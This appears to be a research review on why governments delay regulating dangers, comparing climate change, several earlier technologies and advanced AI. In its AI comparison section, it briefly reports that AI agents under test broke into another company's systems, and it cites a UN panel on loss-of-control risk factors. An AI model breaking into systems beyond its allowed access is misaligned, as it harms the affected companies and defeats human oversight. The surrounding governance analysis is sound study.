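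Politicians' cues and the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. News coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on the same two factors. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and scientific information had very little. According to *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012), Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* raised concern for about a year after its release in 2006. Concern fell in 2007 as Republicans began to question the seriousness of the problem. It recovered briefly in 2009 while Democrats in the House of Representatives were pushing for a climate law, then dropped again when Republicans campaigned against the Senate version. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the financial crash of 2008 also reduced concern.

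The finding that weather does not affect public concern may not hold. In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, Carmichael and Brulle extended the analysis by three years, to 2013, and used a different statistical model. They found that weather did influence concern, while scientific information still had no effect and politicians' cues still mattered. The earlier result is therefore a poor basis for saying that voters ignore the weather. The finding about politicians is more robust, and other kinds of evidence support it. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, since American conservatives often reject the scientific consensus on both. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution,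 which politicians discuss much less.

It is less clear whose cues matter. Brulle and Jenkins emphasise Republican attacks. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 polls, some going back to 1986, and found that scepticism among Republicans was tied especially to messages from Democrats. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether party cues could cause such a reaction. If they are right, Democrats who speak often about the climate may harden Republican scepticism. But saying nothing also has a drawback. Guber and colleagues point out that newspaper coverage and public concern both declined in the years after 2009, when Democrats in Congress had gone quiet on the issue.

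All of the time-series studies have trouble separating cause from effect, and better polling would not fix this. Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, and politicians read polls, so when Republicans attacked climate policy just as concern was falling, they may have been causing the fall, responding to it, or both. Tesler's comparison and the experiment help because they don't depend on the order of events, but neither measures how much of the drop after 2007 was due to politicians.

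### Why governments delayed

The most common explanation for the delay is that climate policy costs money now and brings most of its benefits decades later. When the US Senate debated a climate bill in June 2008, for example, petrol was approaching $4 a gallon. Democrats were reluctant to raise energy costs even slightly, so they left most of the talking to the bill's Republican opponents. The House passed a similar bill in 2009, but the Senate never held a final vote on it.

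A government that accepts the cost still faces a problem economists call time inconsistency. The plan that looks best today may no longer look best when it has to be carried out, and no government can bind its successors. Companies know this, so they hesitate to base investments on a promise about 2050. Many countries dealt with a similar problem over inflation by letting independent central banks set interest rates. Sprinz and Tørstad, who reviewed 72 articles on long-term climate policy, observe that even the European Union has never created an independent climate regulator of that kind.

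But voters don't reject every policy with immediate costs. Who bears the costs seems to matter a great deal, as well as when they fall. Two studies in the review looked at people hurt by climate policy. Bolet and colleagues found that a deal to compensate Spanish coal workers won electoral support among them. Colantone and colleagues found that people affected by a ban on polluting cars in Milan, who got no compensation, moved towards the populist party Lega.

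Short election cycles are also often blamed for delay, and they may well contribute, but they can't be the whole reason. Max Boykoff, who studies climate communication at CU Boulder, argues that a political system built around the next election struggles with effects that will take centuries to unfold. If elections were the main obstacle, leaders who cannot run again should be freer to act, but Dilorenzo and Stone found that democratic leaders at their term limit tend to sign fewer international environmental agreements. Signing is only a rough measure of effort, but democracies also adopt more climate measures than autocracies on average.

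Early research treated free riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own, as the main barrier to climate action. American politics offers some support for this view. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. But Finland, which produces a tiny share of the world's emissions, taxed carbon in 1990 without waiting for other countries, and governments had agreed in 1987 to control ozone-destroying chemicals despite the same temptation to free ride. In 2020, Aklin and Mildenberger questioned whether policymakers really think about the climate in terms of free riding. Much recent research instead examines conflict within countries between those who would gain from cleaner energy and those who would lose. Such conflict better explains why the United States changed course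 each time a different party took power, since the temptation to free ride stayed much the same.

### Organised opposition

The industries with the most to lose from climate policy were well organised. Exxon's own scientists projected global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, whose members included oil, coal and car companies, lobbied against binding emissions targets. American political institutions also favoured these industries. Srinivas Parinandi, a political scientist at CU Boulder, points out that much of the country's fossil fuel lies in states with small populations, such as Wyoming and West Virginia, which have as many senators as California.

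Opposition went well beyond oil companies. Cory and colleagues, also covered in Sprinz and Tørstad's review, found in lobbying records that firms outside the highest-emitting industries did most of the lobbying against climate policy in the United States. Many of these firms sold to heavy emitters or bought from them. High-emitting European firms supported the EU's market in emission permits when it was lenient but increasingly opposed it as it became stricter.

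Showing that companies tried to cause delay is easier than showing how much delay they caused. Grundmann and Scott (2012) analysed newspapers in four developed countries and found that advocates of climate action were far more prominent than sceptics in all of them. This finding is at odds with the popular account that companies filled the news with doubt. Lobbyists may have achieved more by talking to legislators than by persuading newspaper readers, though the study did not cover television or talk radio.

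Much of the debate has also moved on from whether climate change is real. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) collected arguments that people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is a problem. They drew up a list from their own expertise, then used testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media from four countries to refine it into twelve arguments in four groups.

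| Group | Question it answers with "no" | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our job to act? | Individuals should change their habits; other countries emit more; others will take advantage if we go first |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Do we need far-reaching change? | Technology will solve it; fossil fuel companies are part of the solution; we are already leaders; incentives are enough without restrictions |
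| Emphasise the downsides | Is it worth the cost? | Ordinary people will suffer; living standards will collapse; ambitious policies will lose public support |
| Surrender | Is it still possible? | Society can't change that much; it is already too late |

The first group includes BP's campaign asking people to work out their own carbon footprint and the British politician Nigel Farage's question about why a country with 1.8% of global emissions should close its aluminium smelters and steelworks.

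Lamb and colleagues say that they did not measure how often people use these arguments or whether they work. They also accept that many of the arguments contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith, which makes the list hard to apply. Compensation for coal workers in Spain, for example, began from the same worry about ordinary people that appears in the third group. The American law of 2022, which relied mostly on incentives, passed where a cap on emissions had failed, so an advocate who had insisted on restrictions might have ended up with nothing. Replying in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, Stern (2020) similarly argued that supporters of action can cause delay when they demand transformation and dismiss smaller steps.

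### One case with many causes

Most of these explanations draw on the same few years of American politics. Between 2007 and 2010, petrol prices rose sharply, the economy crashed, Republicans turned against climate policy, and sceptics publicised emails stolen from climate researchers at a British university. Public concern fell and the Senate failed to pass a climate bill. Each of those events could have contributed, and there is no way to test whether the bill would have passed without the recession.

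Comparing countries helps a little to explain the delay. Finnish and American politicians had the same science and the same reasons to free ride but acted about twenty years apart, so the difference probably came from within the two countries. But their industries, voting systems and parties all differ, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

The record also doesn't show how much attention is enough to pass a law. News coverage was high in 2009, when the House passed a climate bill that never reached a final vote in the Senate, and again in 2022, when both chambers passed one. The 2022 bill passed an evenly divided Senate on party lines, so it needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. If he had refused, the 34-year decision lag in the table would still be growing, even though the scientific warnings and opinion polls would have been the same.

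Climate change is also a single case picked for its long delay, so it can't show how long governments usually take to respond to a danger. It became a famous example of political delay because the early warnings proved right and the response was slow. Dangers that governments dealt with promptly rarely become famous in the same way.

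## The historical record of earlier technologies: when governments stepped in

The US government set rules for genetic engineering within three years of scientists' first public warning, while Britain took nineteen years to pass a law on test-tube babies. Writers on technology policy usually explain such delays with two ideas, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem. The first is about what officials know and how much power they still have when they learn it, and the second is about how fast they can act.

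### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

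A technology becomes harder to control as people arrange their lives and businesses around it. When the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, many of the city's residents already needed a car to get to work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that checks the dilemma against forty years of cases, describes a related difficulty in fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and political pressure leads officials to allow a larger catch when they are in doubt. Uncertainty can therefore favour an industry even when officials do decide.

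Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, yet the same article counts it as a success. The Three Mile Island accident exposed the public to so little radiation that the expected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and the article puts expected later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of a meltdown, but everyone agreed that one would be terrible, so companies and regulators built several layers of protection into a small number of plants. Ignorance about a risk therefore doesn't rule out control if few organisations run the technology and hardly anyone opposes precaution. Critics of early regulation can also use the coal figure to argue that if strict rules discouraged utilities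 from building nuclear plants, they may have kept more harmful coal plants open.

To cope with the dilemma, Collingridge advised governments to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions they could reverse, and rely on many small units rather than a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

### The pacing problem

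The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that technology was accelerating while the law was, if anything, slowing down, leaving some technologies under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, gives privacy as an example. Legislators write rules for how companies handle data, but the companies have often changed their methods by the time the rules apply.

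Part of the delay comes from procedure. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how American agencies must prepare cost-benefit analyses and undergo White House review before issuing a rule. Their lawyers also rewrite drafts to withstand possible lawsuits. Legal scholars call this gradual hardening of the rulemaking process ossification, and it lengthens the decision lag.

Some critics reject the image of a race between technology and law. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) objects that this image treats technology as an outside force acting on society. The law often acts first, as it did in 1980, when the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that companies could patent the products of biotechnology. That decision helped start the commercial industry that regulators later struggled to follow. Governments that complain of being outpaced by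 a technology may have sped up its development themselves by granting patents and funding research.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson argues that most new technologies need no new law, because the existing law of fraud, contract and negligence already covers the harm they do. He adds that legislators who act early have to guess where the technology is going, and that large companies are best placed to shape the rules to suit themselves. His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it with hackers in mind and made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to certain computers. In 1996, Congress extended the law to practically every machine connected to the internet. On one reading, an employee who checked her personal email at work against company policy was then committing a federal crime. The Supreme Court ruled out that reading only in 2021, in the case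 of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons.

The example is better evidence against careless drafting than against early action, because much of the trouble came from the 1996 amendment, which Congress passed when the internet was already spreading.

A more general argument for waiting comes from finance. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares a regulator to a company that holds a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. Waiting is valuable because the regulator may learn something that changes the decision. A calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a technology has an even chance of being dangerous. A rule costs 40, and passing it now prevents harm worth 100 if the technology is dangerous. If the government waits, it will find out whether the danger is real.

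| Choice | Result if dangerous | Result if harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 100 − 40 = 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Wait; a late rule still prevents 80 | 80 − 40 = 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait; a late rule prevents only 50 | 50 − 40 = 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Rule now that lapses if the technology proves harmless | 100 − 40 = 60 | −10 | 25 |

Waiting is better than a permanent early rule if the late rule still works well. If the industry has become hard to control in the meantime, as Collingridge feared, acting at once is better. An early rule that expires does best with these numbers, because the loss is only 10 if the fears prove wrong. But Marchant and colleagues warn that legislatures often renew expiring rules without reconsidering them, which would make the temporary rule in the last row permanent, like the one in the first.

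Waiting to regulate car exhaust worked fairly well. American regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers cut emissions, and the air improved afterwards. Waiting fails if the damage is sudden or permanent. Rinehart suggests that for risks to human existence, detection matters more than prevention, but detection helps only if somebody can still stop the danger.

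### Six technologies

The table gives dates for six technologies, with two rows for ozone because governments acted on it in stages. The date of the first official inquiry stands in for the start of sustained attention. The lags are differences in years.

| Technology | Warning | Official inquiry | Binding rule | Recognition lag | Decision lag | What brought government in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
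| Atomic energy, US | 1939 | 1939 | 1946 | 0 | 7 | Military interest |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973 | 1974 | 1976 | 1 | 2 | Scientists' own request |
| In vitro fertilisation, Britain | 1971 | 1982 | 1990 | 11 | 8 | Public unease after the first births |
| Ozone: US aerosol ban | 1974 | 1975 | 1978 | 1 | 3 | Scientific warning and cheap substitutes |
| Ozone: Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1975 | 1987 | 1 | 12 | Ozone hole and expected substitutes |
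| Nanotechnology, Britain and EU | 1986 | 2003 | 2009 | 17 | 6 | Campaigners' protests |
| Social media, Britain | 2006 | 2007 | 2023 | 1 | 16 | Visible harm to children |

In four of the six cases, officials began an inquiry within about a year of the warning. Binding rules then took two to sixteen years, so most of the delay in those cases came after officials had started paying attention. In the other two cases, in vitro fertilisation and nanotechnology, the first warnings were about something that did not exist yet.

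**Atomic energy.** The atomic bomb did not exist in 1939, but President Roosevelt had reason to worry that a rival might build one. In a letter dated that August, Albert Einstein told him that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany seemed to be working on the same science. Roosevelt did not hear the letter until October. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein write the letter, took the delay as a sign that Roosevelt was not serious. The Library of Congress (2020) attributes the delay to the messenger, Alexander Sachs, who cautiously held on to the letter until he could present it in person. Roosevelt had set up a committee by 19 October.

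Einstein was asking the government to develop the technology, so this very short recognition lag is weak evidence of how quickly governments restrain one. British ministers also acted quickly in 1812, when weavers were smashing textile machines, but they did so to protect the machines, and made breaking them punishable by death. Congress passed its first law on atomic energy a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Scientists helped defeat an earlier bill, backed by the army, because they thought it gave the military too much control, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The law that passed put a civilian commission in charge.

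**Recombinant DNA.** Biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different species, and in 1973 some of them published a letter warning that the results might be hazardous. The next year, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, to set up a committee. Nisbet and Huge note that the scientists turned to the NIH partly because they thought Congress might otherwise pass a law. Scientists agreed on safety measures at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the NIH issued guidelines in 1976.

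The guidelines applied only to laboratories that took NIH money, but those made up much of the field at the time. Companies pay for most of the work on advanced AI, so no government agency could control it just by threatening to withhold grants. The absence of a disaster also doesn't prove that the scientists judged the risk well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that so little was known about the worst outcomes that they may simply have been lucky.

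**In vitro fertilisation.** Robert Edwards, one of the scientists who developed the technique, called for public oversight in a 1971 article with the lawyer David Sharpe. The first baby was born in 1978, and the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. Two years later, the committee recommended a licensing body and a fourteen-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory. In 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have ended embryo research, and it failed only because opponents used up the debating time. Researchers then campaigned for a law along Warnock's lines, which Parliament passed in 1990. The delay may have produced a better law, since Parliament might have banned the research if it had acted quickly in 1985.

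**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Spray can manufacturers could switch cheaply to other propellants or to pumps, but there was no easy replacement for CFCs in refrigerators, and progress there stalled.

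In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The next year DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made free riding less attractive. Governments signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out.

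Political pressure helped to produce the substitutes that many accounts credit for the treaty. DuPont largely dropped its search for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded, and resumed it when that threat returned. The substitutes then made the politics easier. Officials also took up the discovery within about a year, far sooner than they took up climate change.

**Nanotechnology.** In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler warned of microscopic machines that could copy themselves without limit, which nobody has yet built. In 2003, the campaigning organisation ETC Group called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials, and the British government asked two national academies to investigate. The academies were more concerned about tiny loose particles that people might inhale or absorb. In 2009, the European Union, which then included Britain, passed a rule requiring cosmetics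 companies to label nanomaterials from 2013. The table's seventeen-year recognition lag is counted from Drexler's warning, and there is no lag if it is counted from ETC Group's call. A law passed in 1987 would have regulated machines that did not exist and would not have covered the nanomaterials in sunscreen.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* groups nanotechnology and AI together as technologies so loosely defined that each name covers many activities with different dangers. A law that uses such a name to define its scope can easily cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

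**Social media.** By 2006, American state attorneys general were pressing MySpace to protect children from sexual predators. Britain commissioned a review of children's safety online in 2007, but for years ministers relied mainly on voluntary measures. Pressure for a law grew after the 2017 death of Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm online. Narrower rules for video platforms applied from 2020, and the Online Safety Act followed in 2023. Of the six cases, this one best fits Collingridge's dilemma. The harms were hard to foresee because they depended on how millions of people used the services. By the time they were clear, the platforms were part of everyday life and any control raised questions about free speech.

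### Why plant biotechnology stayed out of American politics

All six technologies eventually became political, but genetically modified crops barely did in the United States, even though farmers planted them widely. Nisbet and Huge examined 767 articles on these crops in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. The two newspapers together published 31 in 1987 and fewer than 20 a year through most of the 1990s, when regulators were approving the first products.

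Coverage of plant biotechnology peaked in 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a modified corn approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and the corn's developer faced losses estimated at $100 million. Reporters later learned that the Environmental Protection Agency had known about the contamination since 1997. A sudden event like this should open a policy window, yet the two papers ran only eight front-page stories on plant biotechnology that year. The story broke during a close presidential election, and the disputed vote count in Florida soon crowded it out of the news.

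Nisbet and Huge attribute the low level of controversy partly to an early regulatory decision. In 1986, the Reagan administration, which also feared that Congress would pass a special law, divided responsibility among three existing agencies and created no new regulation. Agencies would judge a modified food by its physical properties, regardless of how it was produced. Officials could then consider short-term risks to health and the environment, but not the effects on small farmers or moral objections. This left critics few chances to take part and reporters few open conflicts to cover.

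The coverage reflected this. Nisbet and Huge scored each article's use of different frames, or ways of describing the problem, from 0 (absent) to 2 (dominant). Regulatory background averaged at least 1 in four of the six periods they studied, while ethics never averaged above 0.38. From 2000 to 2002, business reporters wrote about a third of the articles, while political and general reporters wrote 12%. In 2001, political and general reporters wrote 25% of the same two papers' coverage of stem cell research, which reached nearly 500 articles.

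The study can't show that technical coverage kept the public calm, because reporters may have written technical stories about a subject that upset few people. There were also no clear victims. In 2001, American health officials tested people who blamed StarLink for allergic reactions and found no evidence that it had caused them. Nisbet and Huge contrast the United States with Europe, where consumer and environmental groups took part in decisions from early on and the EU effectively stopped approving new modified crops in 1998. But Europeans had just lived through mad cow disease, which gave them a separate reason to distrust official assurances about food.

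As with climate change, the length of the delay depends on which rule one counts as the government's response. Existing agencies were making binding decisions about genetically modified crops long before most voters had heard of such crops, but Congress did not require labels on genetically modified food until 2016.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The table includes only technologies that eventually got a binding rule, because a decision lag can't be measured until a rule exists. The table would look the same even if half of the technologies that experts warn about never got one, so it makes governments look more responsive than they are.

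Choosing different cases can bias the record in the opposite direction. Dickinson fills his history with alarms that now look foolish, such as those over magazines and elevators, and concludes that legislators usually overreact. A sounder study would follow every technological danger that experts had named by a fixed date, perhaps 1990, whatever came of it. Ord (2022), who studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about other technologies, recommends treating such a history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

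A few selected cases can still show that something is possible. Governments regulated recombinant DNA research before any disaster had occurred, and they agreed to the Montreal Protocol before the science was certain. These cases are much weaker evidence of what usually happens, but they suggest that circumstances matter more than the strength of the warning. The NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke its rules, and spray can manufacturers already had another propellant available. Advocates of rules for advanced AI would need to find a similar advantage or else expect a delay closer to the one for social media.

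## Direct comparisons of climate change and AI as problems for government

Researchers often list climate change and AI together as long-term problems but rarely compare them in detail. *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2025) compares them on eight attributes that affect how hard a problem is to govern. The table describes both problems on those attributes as of the end of 2026.

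| Attribute | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Strong agreement on the cause, less on how fast the harm will grow | Agreement that AI is improving quickly, little on how likely the worst outcomes are |
| Spatiality (where causes and harms lie) | Every country emits, and every country is affected | A few countries build the most capable systems, but harm can occur anywhere |
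| Temporality | Decades to centuries | Mostly years, though some experts expect the gravest harms much later |
| Linearity | Damage grows with each fraction of a degree, with possible sudden shifts | Abilities grow fairly steadily, but a dangerous one could appear without warning |
| Path dependence | Carbon dioxide and power stations last for decades | Firms come to rely on AI, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
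| Accountability | Nobody can trace a flood to a single emitter | The developer is easy to identify, but several parties may share the blame for what an AI agent does |
| Capacity to address | Cheap substitutes exist for many uses of fossil fuels | Safeguards are improving more slowly than abilities |
| Costs | Trillions of dollars over decades | Little for safety work, much more if governments slow development |

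Ojanen suggests that climate change might be the harder long-term problem because it involves a clearer conflict between generations: people alive today must pay to protect people not yet born. That doesn't make AI easier overall, because a government that adopts a weak AI policy may have only a few years to correct it.

Both problems could also cause lock-in, a change that no later government could undo. Ojanen's examples are warming that crosses a tipping point and misaligned advanced AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ojanen concludes that governments should take precautions even though these outcomes are uncertain.

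Some older judgements about AI already look out of date. In *Governing the unprecedented*, Josephine Schwab, who has worked on both climate governance and AI, objects to a comparison that called AI a "sectoral" risk with "intermittent" effects and "low to medium" economic stakes. Schwab does not name the study, but the labels resemble Ojanen's attributes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, reported in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, which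 would make the risk much broader than "sectoral". But it did not predict a severe loss of control, so lock-in through misaligned AI remains a possibility whose likelihood nobody can reliably estimate.

"Low to medium" is also out of date if it measures the stakes, but it may still be right if it measures the cost of protection. Bauer and Wagner, in *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition*, argue that AI, like clean energy, needs trillions of dollars of upfront investment, and that relative employment in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI, such as customer service and software development, has fallen by 16% in three years. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from about 2023, calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial next to that of rebuilding the world's energy system.

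### Whether AI is a long problem

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, told Maertens (2024) in *Governing long problems* that climate change is a long problem, meaning one whose causes and effects span more than one human generation. Some of the carbon dioxide from the first coal burned in the Industrial Revolution is still in the air. Hale thinks long problems are politically hard for three reasons.

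One difficulty is shadow interests, meaning that the people who will suffer most do not exist yet and so can't vote or lobby. Another is institutional lag. Institutions have to last in order to work, but the problem keeps changing. The UN climate system, for example, still uses its 1992 definition of industrialised countries. The third is what Hale calls the early action paradox. Governments need to act on a long problem before its effects appear, but that is when uncertainty is greatest and few voters care, so action is easy to oppose. *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded* (Milan, 2024) quotes Hale's further point that supporters of a long-term policy must defend it permanently, while opponents need only one victory to block it.

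AI does not fit the definition well, because researchers expect many of its effects within years. Düvel defines long-term problems by outcomes in "the distant future", which would also exclude most problems caused by AI. But the publisher's description of Hale's *Long Problems* counts "technology governance" among them, and the possibility of lock-in is a reason to agree. If people lost control of an AI system in 2030 and never regained it, the effects would last for generations even though the causes took only a few years.

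AI shares many of the political difficulties of a long problem such as climate change, though to differing degrees and over a shorter time. Shadow interests matter less for AI because most of the people it could harm in the next decade are already alive and many can vote, which should make the delay shorter than it was for climate change. Institutional lag matters at least as much, because a rule about AI can become outdated in two years rather than twenty. The early action paradox applies fully to AI's gravest harms.

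This affects which of Hale's remedies would help. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and Finland and Kenya have parliamentary committees with a similar purpose. These bodies represent future generations, who are not the main group missing from debates about AI. Hale also recommends "trustee" institutions modeled on independent central banks. A regulator like this could update technical rules for AI without waiting for a new law each time.

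A review of Hale's book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review points out that as climate damage grows, governments become more absorbed in emergencies and less willing to deal with the cause. Similarly, if AI led to large layoffs, politicians would have good reason to work on unemployment benefits and might have even less time for the safety of the next model.

### What the two problems have in common

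Uncertainty will probably lengthen the delay over AI more than it did over climate change, because AI is harder to measure. Second Thoughts points out that global warming can be measured objectively, while AI capabilities cannot, and AI risks are even harder to measure. Even though warming can be measured, campaigners have struggled to say how much is too much. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, describes how the movement had to replace an all-or-nothing message with "every fraction of a degree matters". The campaigner suspects that nobody will be able to pinpoint when AI becomes dangerous either.

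Some economists draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. In 2014 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that an unlikely climate catastrophe can justify strong policy, and a 2026 article in the magazine Resources applies his argument to AI. If a technology has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of damage, a 9% chance of doing 10 and a 1% chance of doing 1,000, the expected damage is 0.9 + 0.9 + 10 = 11.8 units. The least likely outcome accounts for about 85% of that, so more research on the other two would barely change the total. But nobody can show whether the right figure for AI is 1% or 0.01%, and at 0.01% the catastrophe would add only 0.1 units.

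In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, Wiener and Rowell (2025) apply lessons from climate policy to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Wiener argued in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that the public tends to worry less than experts do about rare catastrophes, partly because nobody remembers one. Climate change has become less remote as people live through floods and fires, but they might have no similar experience before the worst kind of AI accident.

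Free riding should also lengthen the delay, although many AI rules mainly protect a country's own people. A government can stop employers from using biased hiring software whatever its neighbours decide. Free riding is therefore a poor explanation for having no AI rules, but a better one for the lack of limits on the most capable systems.

Diffuse harm lengthens the delay because it gives few people a strong reason to organise. Where AI's harms are concentrated, people have reacted quickly. Resources cites a report that local opposition in the United States had halted or delayed about $156 billion of potential investment in data centres. People who live beside a building site know they are affected and can object at the same council meeting, whereas the risks of advanced AI are spread over everybody and have no equivalent local forum.

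Powerful producers have reasons to resist strict rules in both cases, but AI companies admitted the danger much earlier than oil companies did. In October 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the world must treat AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis and proposed starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. Such admissions should shorten the recognition lag, because officials don't have to wait for outsiders to prove the danger. They may not shorten the decision lag much, since a company can support regulation in general and still lobby against a particular bill.

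### Where AI differs from climate change

The difference people mention most often is speed. According to the UN panel's first report, the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months (Reuters, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). This could shorten the delay, because harm may arrive while the politicians who ignored the warnings are still in office. But speed also worsens the pacing problem. For example, governments began trying to regulate deepfake pornography, fake sexual images of real people, only in 2019, years after it had appeared, and their rules were too rigid to cover new uses (Route Fifty, *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*, 2025). Speed therefore probably shortens the recognition lag but makes each year of the decision lag more harmful.

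Almost everyone burns fossil fuels, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI. Regulators therefore have few organisations to watch, which should shorten the delay, as it did for nuclear safety. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, thinks it unlikely that India, Russia or Brazil will ever dominate AI the way they contribute to emissions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues instead that AI development involves more diverse actors than climate change does. That is hard to accept for the most capable systems, but fair for the many people who adapt downloadable models. Concentration has a drawback for diplomacy, because a treaty that needs both the United States and China fails if either refuses.

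Users benefit from AI immediately and would notice if a government restricted it, which should lengthen the delay. Drivers notice a fuel tax too, but new technology has eased the conflict between climate policy and consumers' immediate interests. According to Second Thoughts, solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did recently, and solar power is now cheaper than coal. Its author doubts that safe AI will ever have a similar commercial advantage over unsafe AI. This seems too pessimistic about everyday failures, because a business will pay extra for an agent that doesn't delete its files. The doubt is more convincing for catastrophes, because most of the victims would never have bought the product.

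The same post argues that slow permits and lawsuits now mostly hold up clean energy, so they delay the solution to climate change, whereas with AI they delay the source of the risk. A government too divided to pass an AI law may therefore slow AI down by accident, because it also fails to make data centres and power lines easier to build.

Military rivalry should lengthen any delay in restraining AI. American politicians resented China's exemption from the Kyoto targets because they feared for American industry. Perlo notes that this dispute never involved national security fears like those in the competition over AI. A government that suspects its rival of cheating on an emissions treaty risks losing some trade, but if the treaty covers AI, it may fear losing a war. Rivalry can make officials pay attention sooner, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1939, but they then tend to ask how to build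 the technology faster. American and Chinese leaders still discussed AI in 2026, so rivalry has not ruled out diplomacy.

Experts also agree less about AI than about the climate. Perlo contrasts Yoshua Bengio, who sees AI as a possible threat to human existence, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such claims "complete B.S." Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* takes a middle position, arguing that the threat is not yet pressing but that AI companies will eventually have to deal with it. Such disagreement should lengthen the delay, because officials who prefer to wait can cite distinguished scientists who support their view.

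Governments can act before experts agree, though. According to Perlo, the very strong consensus that people were causing climate change dates from 2001. By then governments had signed the 1992 convention and agreed the Kyoto targets. At the convention's first conference, in Berlin in 1995, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, acknowledged the differences of opinion but warned countries not to "close their eyes".

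### Scientific panels

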